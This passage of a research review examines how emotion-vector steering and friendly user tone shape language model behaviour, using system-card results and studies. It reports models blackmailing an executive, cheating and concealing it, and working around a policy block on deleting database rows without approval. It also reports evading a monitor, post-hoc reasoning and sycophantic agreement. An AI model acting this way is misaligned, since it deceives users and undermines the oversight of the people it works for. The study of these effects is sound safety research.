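A low blackmail rate did not always mean good behaviour. When steered more strongly away from calm, the model often told the whole company about the executive's affair, which does not count as blackmail. With steering towards anger, blackmail peaked at a low strength (0.025) and fell at higher strengths, apparently because the model stopped planning and exposed the executive instead.

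Steering the model towards happy or towards sad reduced blackmail. Suppressing nervousness increased it, and the model expressed few moral reservations as it deliberated. Without steering, the model usually voiced some ethical concern, even when it went on to blackmail the executive.

### Which pattern fits these results

Neither valence nor arousal alone can explain all of these results. Pleasant emotions increased destructive actions and sycophancy but reduced blackmail, and sadness also reduced blackmail. Among low-arousal emotions, calm reduced blackmail and cheating, but peaceful and relaxed vectors increased destructive actions. Suppressing nervousness, a high-arousal emotion, made blackmail more common.

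The results are easier to reconcile if emotions affect both a model's motive to act and its restraint. In the blackmail and cheating tests, the model is under pressure, and desperation may strengthen its motive to take extreme measures, while calm or happiness may weaken it. In the coding sessions, the model already has a strong motive to finish the user's task, so the result depends more on whether it stops to think. Frustration and paranoia seem to encourage this, while peacefulness seems to discourage it. Nervousness may restrain the model in the blackmail test, which would explain why suppressing it made the model bolder. Sadness could reduce blackmail by lowering the model's sense of agency.

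This explanation came after the results, and an account with two separate factors can fit almost any pattern. It still suggests which experiments are most relevant to harmful requests. A model has little at stake when a stranger asks for help with a scam, and its training to be helpful already gives it a motive to comply. Restraint should therefore matter more than pressure, as in the coding sessions, and a calm, pleasant emotion should raise compliance.

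The evidence from prompts does not support the claim that positive tone greatly reduces a model's scrutiny of harmful requests. In Kuznetsov and colleagues' test, relaxing passages barely changed compliance, although the requests may have been too blatantly harmful to reveal a small effect.

Sun and colleagues found that higher arousal lowers refusal, which only partly fits the Claude results. It agrees with the effect of calm on blackmail and cheating, but seems to conflict with the finding that frustration and paranoia made Mythos Preview more careful. This may be partly because the low end of their arousal axis is closer to gloom than to peacefulness. Their anger and fear vectors raised refusals, consistent with the Mythos Preview results, but so did their joy vector, which those results would not predict.

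### Emotions or situations

These explanations all assume that the vectors represent emotions. Peiris (2026) questions this in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* and sets out two hypotheses. The first is that the model has functional emotions, which drive its behaviour. The second is that it represents features of its situation, such as how many options remain, whether anyone is watching and whether an action can be undone.

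People describe situations in emotional language, so a vector built from stories about desperate characters will also capture what desperate situations have in common. Under the second hypothesis, steering with that vector works because it changes how the model represents its situation. Emotion vectors would not capture any part of that representation that has no emotional counterpart.

Peiris points out that paranoia and perfectionism had the same effect on Mythos Preview, although one is an emotional state and the other a character trait. Both could be moving the model towards a situation that calls for care. This argument is reasonable, and mood-based explanations don't account for the trait vectors as simply.

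Peiris also draws on the model's attempts at tasks it could not complete. The "desperate" reading rose while attempts failed and fell once the model found a way forward, even an illegitimate one. In one case, the "hopeful" and "satisfied" readings rose as the model confidently presented a wrong proof of something unprovable. Peiris takes this as a sign that the readings follow the stage of the work. But people also feel satisfied with wrong answers, so this is weak evidence against an emotional interpretation.

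In the cheating test, steering Sonnet 4.5 towards desperation made it cheat more without any sign of desperation in its text, while steering it away from calm made it cheat more and write agitated text in capitals. The wording of an answer is therefore a poor guide to the representations that influenced it. Peiris argues that a real driver of the behaviour should also show in the writing, but this does not follow, since a desperate person can sound composed.

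To decide between the hypotheses, Peiris proposes taking emotion readings from two episodes in which an early version of Mythos Preview broke a rule or cheated and then tried to hide it. Anthropic analysed these episodes with other tools and did not report emotion readings. If the readings stayed flat while directions for concealment were strongly active, the representations that matter would lie outside the emotion vectors. If the readings rose and fell with the concealment directions, the result would support the emotional interpretation.

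Flat readings would matter for safety, because a monitor based on emotions could then miss deliberate concealment. They would be less informative about the careless actions, where emotion steering clearly had an effect. Matching readings wouldn't settle the question either, because the second hypothesis also predicts emotion readings wherever situations and emotions overlap.

Researchers could test this more directly by extracting a direction from unemotional descriptions of situations in which nothing can go wrong, removing that direction from the "peaceful" vector and steering the model with the remainder. If the remainder no longer increased destructive actions, the original effect probably came from making the situation seem safe.

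If peaceful steering works that way, a cheerful greeting should reduce deliberation only when it makes the situation look safer. A greeting alone gives little information about whether a command will destroy data or whether a request is a scam. On this reading, the second hypothesis is close to the mood-as-information account.

### Evidence from later Claude models

None of the system cards for Claude Opus 4.8, Mythos 5, Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, published between May and September 2026, lists a repeat of the emotion-steering experiment. The behaviour has varied across models. Anthropic reported substantially fewer reckless and destructive actions from Opus 4.8 than from Opus 4.7, but the later Mythos 5 was more prone to them than some recent models.

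Anthropic used emotion readings to monitor sessions during Mythos 5's training. A high reading for "resigned" led researchers to a long coding session that the model eventually ended. A tool that translates activations into short descriptions suggested that the model was representing tiredness and a growing risk of mistakes. This fits the idea that unpleasant emotions are associated with stopping, but a high reading for "bored" led researchers to a session in which the model cheated. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they don't show which pattern is more common.

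One test of Mythos 5 varied the user's tone. Anthropic gave the model a record of coding work that contained obvious failures, asked it to summarise the work, and checked whether it mentioned the failures unprompted. Some requests were neutral, and others began with "Looks like you did a great job!" Mythos 5 did slightly worse than Opus 4.8 and much better than earlier Claude models, but Anthropic does not compare the results for praise and neutral wording in its discussion. That comparison would help show whether positive tone reduces scrutiny, although the praise also implies that the user thinks the work succeeded.

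Unfriendly wording may also matter. Anthropic found that earlier Claude models showed an aversion to tasks that a user presented coldly or contemptuously, but Sonnet 5 did not. This aversion was a preference about tasks, so it does not show that the earlier models examined cold requests more carefully.

### Does more reasoning make refusals more reliable?

If pleasant emotions make a model less careful by reducing its deliberation, requiring it to deliberate should help. This generally helped in the Mythos Preview sessions, but it may help less when the model has already recognised the harm and is inclined to comply anyway. Persuasion still raised compliance in the three reasoning models that Meincke and colleagues tested in 2026. They did not test the same models without reasoning, so their results don't show whether reasoning made the models harder to persuade.

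A model can also deliberate after it has already decided. In some sessions with an early version of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that the model reasoned at length about whether to take a harmful action, although its activations suggested that it had already decided to take it. In others, the model seemed to represent the request as a test of whether it would refuse, and complied anyway. These findings rely on the tool that translates activations into words, which sometimes produces false details. Anthropic's monitoring had also already flagged these sessions, so they show that this can happen but not how often.

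In a session with an early version of Opus 5, a policy blocked the model from deleting rows in a live database. In its written reasoning, the model considered both a workaround and the safe option of handing the job back to the user, then chose the workaround. Its activations just before it acted suggested that it represented the user as having approved, though the user had not.

A model can also use its reasoning to justify complying. When a system prompt asked Mythos 5.1 to support a conspiracy theory, such as a faked moon landing, the model sometimes recognised in its reasoning that the claim was false but went along with it, partly because it judged that the answer would do little harm. This was a test of honesty, but a model could treat a borderline harmful request in the same way.

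A model given more room to reason may not use it. In one test, Anthropic told Mythos 5.1 to complete a harmful side task without alerting a monitor. The model's success rate was nearly the same whether deliberation was off, low or at maximum, but even at maximum it wrote very little reasoning. The researchers had also searched for the instructions that made the model stealthiest, so the result reflects its ability under pressure more than its inclination.

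Models also differ in how closely their actions follow their reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute gave Claude models partly completed work that undermined safety research and had them continue it. Reasoning and output disagreed in 15.6% of cases for Mythos 5 and 1.6% for Opus 5. Longer deliberation is likely to be a better safeguard in a model like Opus 5, whose output usually follows its reasoning.

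None of these results measures how the amount of reasoning affects a model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Measuring this would require testing matched pairs of borderline requests at several enforced lengths of deliberation. If reasoning improves scrutiny, *d*′ should rise with its length, whereas only *c* should change if reasoning just makes the model more cautious.

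## What training could teach a model about friendly requests

If friendly wording changes how often a model refuses, the model must have learned this in training. The model could have learned it from the human text used in pretraining, from raters who like agreeable answers, or from safety examples that rarely sound friendly.

### Friendliness in human text

In human writing, people often thank or compliment someone just before that person helps them. A model that learns to predict text should therefore assign a higher probability to a helpful reply after a warm message than after a rude one. Meincke and colleagues partly explained their persuasion results this way.

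If this account is right, a model that has only been pretrained should write helpful replies more often after warm requests than after flat ones, even when the request is for a harmless favour. If it writes them equally often, the account is wrong. The experiments on tone and refusal used post-trained models, so they can't test this prediction.

Sofroniew and colleagues found some indirect evidence when they compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its pretrained-only version. The two had broadly similar emotion readings and preferences among activities, but the finished model consistently had a weaker preference for unsafe and misaligned tasks. Much of the model's emotional response to a message therefore seems to come from pretraining, and some of its aversion to harmful tasks from later training.

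Human text also includes friendly requests made with bad intent, such as those from swindlers who flatter their victims. A model could learn to associate lavish praise from a stranger with harmful requests and a simple thank-you with ordinary ones. Pretraining alone therefore gives no reason to expect that every kind of friendliness will raise compliance.

### Tone as evidence of intent

Pretraining could also teach a model that friendly people ask for harmful things less often. If that is true, a model that considers tone is using real, though probably weak, evidence.

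Chat logs give a rough idea of how much tone can reveal. Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, examined 1.5 million user messages from 2023, mostly from a website where people compare chat models. They used a word list to find hostile messages, including insults, threats and attempts to override the model's rules. OpenAI's moderation filter had separately flagged messages with content such as hate, violence or sexual material. Their counts imply the following rates:

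| Messages | Number | Flagged for content |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1,498,473 | 3.65% |
| On the hostile list | 31,755 | 38.6% |
| Not on the hostile list | 1,466,718 | 2.9% |

Bayes' rule turns such counts into a judgement about a new request:

odds of harm after seeing the tone = odds before × (share of harmful requests with that tone / share of harmless requests with that tone)

About 77.6% of the flagged messages contained none of the listed hostile wording, compared with 98.6% of the others, a ratio of 0.79. The ratio for hostile wording is about 17. Suppose that 10% of the people who send a borderline request mean harm, and that these ratios apply. A civil user then has about an 8% chance of meaning harm and a hostile one about 65%, so a model could reasonably help the first and question the second. But if a request is 99% likely to be harmful, civil wording lowers that only to 98.7%,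 so a model that helps with an obvious scam because the user is charming is making a mistake.

The ratio for hostility is probably too high. The word list includes sexual demands and insults, which the moderation filter also flags, so some overlap between hostile and flagged messages is automatic. Flagged content is also a poor measure of harmful intent, and a message without insults isn't necessarily warm, so we can't tell from the logs how much a cheerful greeting reveals about intent.

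They do suggest that hostility is much stronger evidence about intent than its absence, because most people with bad requests are civil. This could explain why, in the disinformation study by Vinay and colleagues, rude wording lowered compliance in two models far more than polite wording raised it.

A model that used tone this way would look more lenient toward friendly requests in an experiment. Friendly wording would lower its estimate of harm by the same factor for harmful and harmless requests, which would change the criterion *c* but not *d*′. The experimenter sends the same requests in every tone, so tone carries no information about harm there, and a habit that works on real traffic looks like an error. A researcher could test this explanation by telling the model that software had added the greeting automatically. If the greeting still had its full effect, the model would not be treating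 it as evidence about the user.

Friendliness is also easy to fake, and praise can even be a sign that a request is harmful. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied two collections of real chats and found that prompts whose answers drew praise were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen prompts. In the examples they read, some users praised models for not refusing inappropriate requests, and some encouraged a model to continue with a harmful task. A user who thanks a model for its last answer may therefore deserve slightly more scrutiny, depending on what that answer was.

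### What raters reward

Preference tuning could make a model's refusals depend on tone even if tone were unrelated to intent. Raters may find a refusal rude when it follows a friendly message, and choose the helpful answer more often than they would after a neutral message. Over many comparisons, the model would learn to refuse friendly users less often.

If this explanation is right, the effect should appear or grow during preference tuning. Researchers could test this directly by showing raters a refusal and a helpful answer to the same borderline request and varying only the user's tone. If raters chose the refusal equally often regardless of tone, the explanation would lose its main support.

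Most of the existing evidence concerns sycophancy, although *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* found little link between sycophancy and refusal. By 2024, Perez, Sharma and their colleagues had documented that models trained on human feedback deferred to users when answering questions. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, cite related work in which optimising for human preferences made answers less accurate while making them seem more helpful. They suggest that raters may unintentionally reward warmth over correctness. OpenAI also reversed an update to GPT-4o's personality because of concerns about sycophancy.

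Learning from users' own reactions could be riskier than learning from paid raters. Liu and colleagues found users praising models for fulfilling inappropriate requests, and training on praised answers would reward that behaviour directly. They warn against simply promoting answers that drew positive feedback. However, they studied praise that came after an answer, so their finding better explains why a model would comply more in general than why it would comply more with friendly requests.

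### Models trained to be warmer

In the preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), Ibrahim and colleagues tested the effects of training models to give warmer answers. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 model responses from 1,617 real conversations in a warmer style and told it to keep every factual detail the same. They then trained five models, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o, on the results.

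The warm models made more mistakes on all four sets of questions. Errors rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common falsehoods, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and disinformation, and 4.9 on trivia. The original error rates ranged from 4% to 35%. (The abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, well above these averages.)

The gap between warm and original models also depended on what the user added to the question:

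| Addition to the question | Extra errors by warm models |
|---|---|
| None | 7.4 points |
| Sadness | 11.9 points |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 points |
| A wrong belief | 11 points |

Happiness in a user's message made no significant difference to the accuracy gap between the warmth-trained and original models, and admiration narrowed it. So warmth training did not make models especially error-prone with happy or admiring users. Sadness widened the gap more than any other emotional or social addition, perhaps because contradicting a sad person seems unkind. These figures only compare the two versions of each model, so they don't show whether a user's happiness made both less accurate.

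To check whether training itself had raised error rates, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations with the answers rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and emotionally neutral). These models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher to 13 points lower than the original models' rates. The cold models consistently made fewer errors than the warm ones, a difference that was statistically significant in 79% of the conditions.

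This is good evidence that something in the warm style caused the errors, but the instructions for that style asked for more than friendly words. They also asked for answers that validated the user's feelings, and a model could easily extend that to validating the user's beliefs. The cold answers left out both the friendliness and the validation, so we can't tell from the control which of them mattered.

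Models trained to be warmer refused at rates similar to the original models on AdvBench, a set of plainly harmful requests. This may be partly because the researchers deliberately kept refusals in the training data, so the training also included warm refusals. The test could also have missed a small change in leniency because it used only plainly harmful requests.

Telling three of the study's models to be warm in a system prompt, with no extra training, also lowered accuracy, though less consistently. The models must already have linked warmth with going along with people. That link could have come from human text or from earlier preference tuning, since all of them had been through post-training before the study began.

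### Safety examples in the wrong tone

A third possibility is that the model learned to refuse from mostly neutral or hostile examples, and this training doesn't generalize to friendly wording. The model would then refuse fewer harmful requests when they sounded friendly, while its answers to harmless requests stayed the same. Unlike the explanations based on evidence or raters, this one predicts a fall in *d*′, which makes it the closest to the scrutiny claim. Adding harmful requests with friendly wording to the safety data should remove the effect, and the explanation would be wrong if it did not.

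No known study has tested this directly with friendly wording. The closest evidence comes from Xiao et al., who trained models on harmless requests in one style and then tested them on harmful requests. Refusal weakened most when the two styles matched. For example, training Llama 3.1 8B on 10,000 harmless requests for poems raised its compliance with harmful requests for poems by 39 percentage points. Adding safety examples in mixed styles reduced the rise to 17 points. Using just 50 safety examples written as requests for poems left compliance slightly below its original level.

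Friendly wording could work the same way, since "please" and "thank you" must be common in harmless training requests. But Xiao et al. tested lists, poems, news stories, legal documents, Shakespearean English and computer code. Unlike a greeting, these styles change the kind of answer the user wants.

Safety training can also have the opposite effect. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue that models learn to associate refusal with everything in a harmful example, including innocent phrases such as "Can you help me". They removed the harmful parts of the training requests. A version of Llama 3 without safeguards refused 4% of the resulting requests before safety training and 71% afterwards, even though the training included ordinary harmless examples. When they reworded the requests to be less like the originals, the refusal rate fell to 45%.

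If many harmful training examples are polite, politeness could make a model refuse more. Xue and colleagues didn't test polite phrases separately from the subject of the request, so we can't tell from their results how strong that effect would be. They did show that the balance between harmful and harmless examples matters. One model refused 96% of ordinary school mathematics problems after training with a standard set of about 22,000 harmless examples, but only 1% after training with 248 harmless examples that resembled the harmful ones. With the smaller set, however, it complied with 8% of harmful requests on SORRY-Bench, up from 1%.

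What a model learns about friendly wording therefore depends on whether such wording is more common in the harmless training examples or the harmful ones, and little is known about this. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, found that AdvBench and HarmBench rely heavily on openly negative words, but these are test sets, and developers' training data may differ. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes one training set that goes against this pattern, made by turning harmful web pages into conversations in which an assistant refuses, with instructions to keep the tone respectful throughout.

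The way developers write the refusals used in training may matter as well. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), models trained only on the reasons for refusing answered more harmless requests that looked harmful than models trained on a stock refusal followed by the same reasons. Varying the stock refusal in 15 ways closed only part of the gap. Training on the reasons alone seems to make a model less easily misled by alarming words, and it might do the same for friendly words, though the experiment didn't test this.

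For models with public training data, such as OLMo, researchers could count how often friendly phrases appear in harmful and harmless examples, then check whether the difference predicts how much a friendly tone changes the model's scrutiny of harmful requests.

### GPT-4 on ordinary and sensitive questions

Safety training might even make a model less responsive to tone. In *ChatGPT Reads Your Tone and Responds Accordingly — Until It Doesn't*, Bardol (2025) gave GPT-4 neutral, positive and negative versions of 52 questions. GPT-4 gave positive answers to half of the positive prompts, 15% of the neutral ones and 35% of the negative ones. It gave negative answers to only 12% of the negative prompts. Bardol calls this "emotional rebound" and suggests that preference tuning taught the model to comfort frustrated users.

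Bardol reports that the effect of tone disappeared on sensitive topics such as justice and gun control, and attributes this to safety training. But by the paper's own measure, the effect only shrank. The distance between the patterns of answers to positive and negative prompts was 1.43 for everyday topics and 0.53 for sensitive ones (0 would mean no difference). Another table is harder to reconcile with the claim, because it lists 67% of the answers to negative prompts on sensitive topics as negative, but none of the answers to positive prompts.

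The prompts also differed in more than tone, which makes the study closer to a test of sycophancy than of mood. The positive version of a question about coffee said it was obvious that coffee improves concentration and asked the model to agree, while the negative version called the idea dubious. These are leading questions, and neither is especially warm or angry. GPT-4 then rated its own answers as affirmative, negative or neutral, so a "positive" answer was one that agreed with the statement.

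Even if the difference between topics is real, safety training may not be the cause. The evidence on gun control is mixed, so a balanced answer is often accurate however the user asks. These results also don't measure refusal, and a model whose answers about politics stay the same across tones can still respond to tone in a harmful request.

### Emotion readings before and after post-training

Anthropic's comparisons of its models before and after post-training give more direct evidence of how this stage changes a model's emotional response. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, readings for happy and excited emotions fell after post-training. They should have risen if preference tuning mainly taught the model to share the user's enthusiasm.

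Sofroniew and colleagues gave the same prompts to a model before and after post-training and took emotion readings just before each answer. Post-training raised the readings for subdued emotions such as "brooding", "reflective" and "gloomy", and lowered them for lively ones, both pleasant ("playful", "enthusiastic") and unpleasant ("spiteful"). Overall, valence and arousal both fell. The changes were very similar for neutral and emotionally charged prompts (r = 0.90), so post-training seems to have changed the model's general manner more than its reactions to particular situations.

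One prompt praised the model as the wisest AI the user had ever met. The pretrained-only version said it was flattered but not perfect. The post-trained version said that such praise "makes me a bit uncomfortable", and had lower readings for "happy" and "jubilant". This single example shows that post-training doesn't always make a model respond more enthusiastically to flattery. It is weaker evidence about preference tuning alone, because post-training combines several methods and Anthropic may have trained specifically against sycophancy.

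Mythos Preview showed little such shift in emotion, but its readings for careful traits rose. Anthropic compared two versions of the model on identical, partly completed coding sessions, whereas Sofroniew and colleagues chose many emotionally challenging prompts. The results may therefore differ because of the prompts as much as the models. The Mythos Preview result still suggests that a developer can make a model more careful without changing how it represents emotion.

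Pleasant wording also had little effect on the finished Mythos Preview's emotion readings. Anthropic reworded 90 questions about the model's own circumstances to sound positive. The rewording changed the joy and sadness readings just before the answer only slightly compared with the difference between these questions and messages from distressed users. In one example, valence was higher while the model processed the positive question, but the difference had disappeared by the time it began to answer. The questions weren't requests for help. Anthropic also doesn't report the same test on the pretrained-only version, so post-training may not be responsible for the small effect.

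The origin of a tone effect may be easier to find in specific training data than in general changes in emotion. Anthropic compared how often Mythos Preview misbehaved before and after post-training. Cheating on tasks and overeagerness had increased most, while destructive actions and concealment had decreased modestly. The researchers struggled to trace these changes to particular internal representations, partly because the same representation often had different effects before and after training. In some cases, they had more success searching the training data for key phrases and commands, which turned up examples that had rewarded closely related behaviour. A tendency to scrutinise friendly requests less could have a similarly specific source, such as a batch of training conversations in which cheerful users always got what they asked for.
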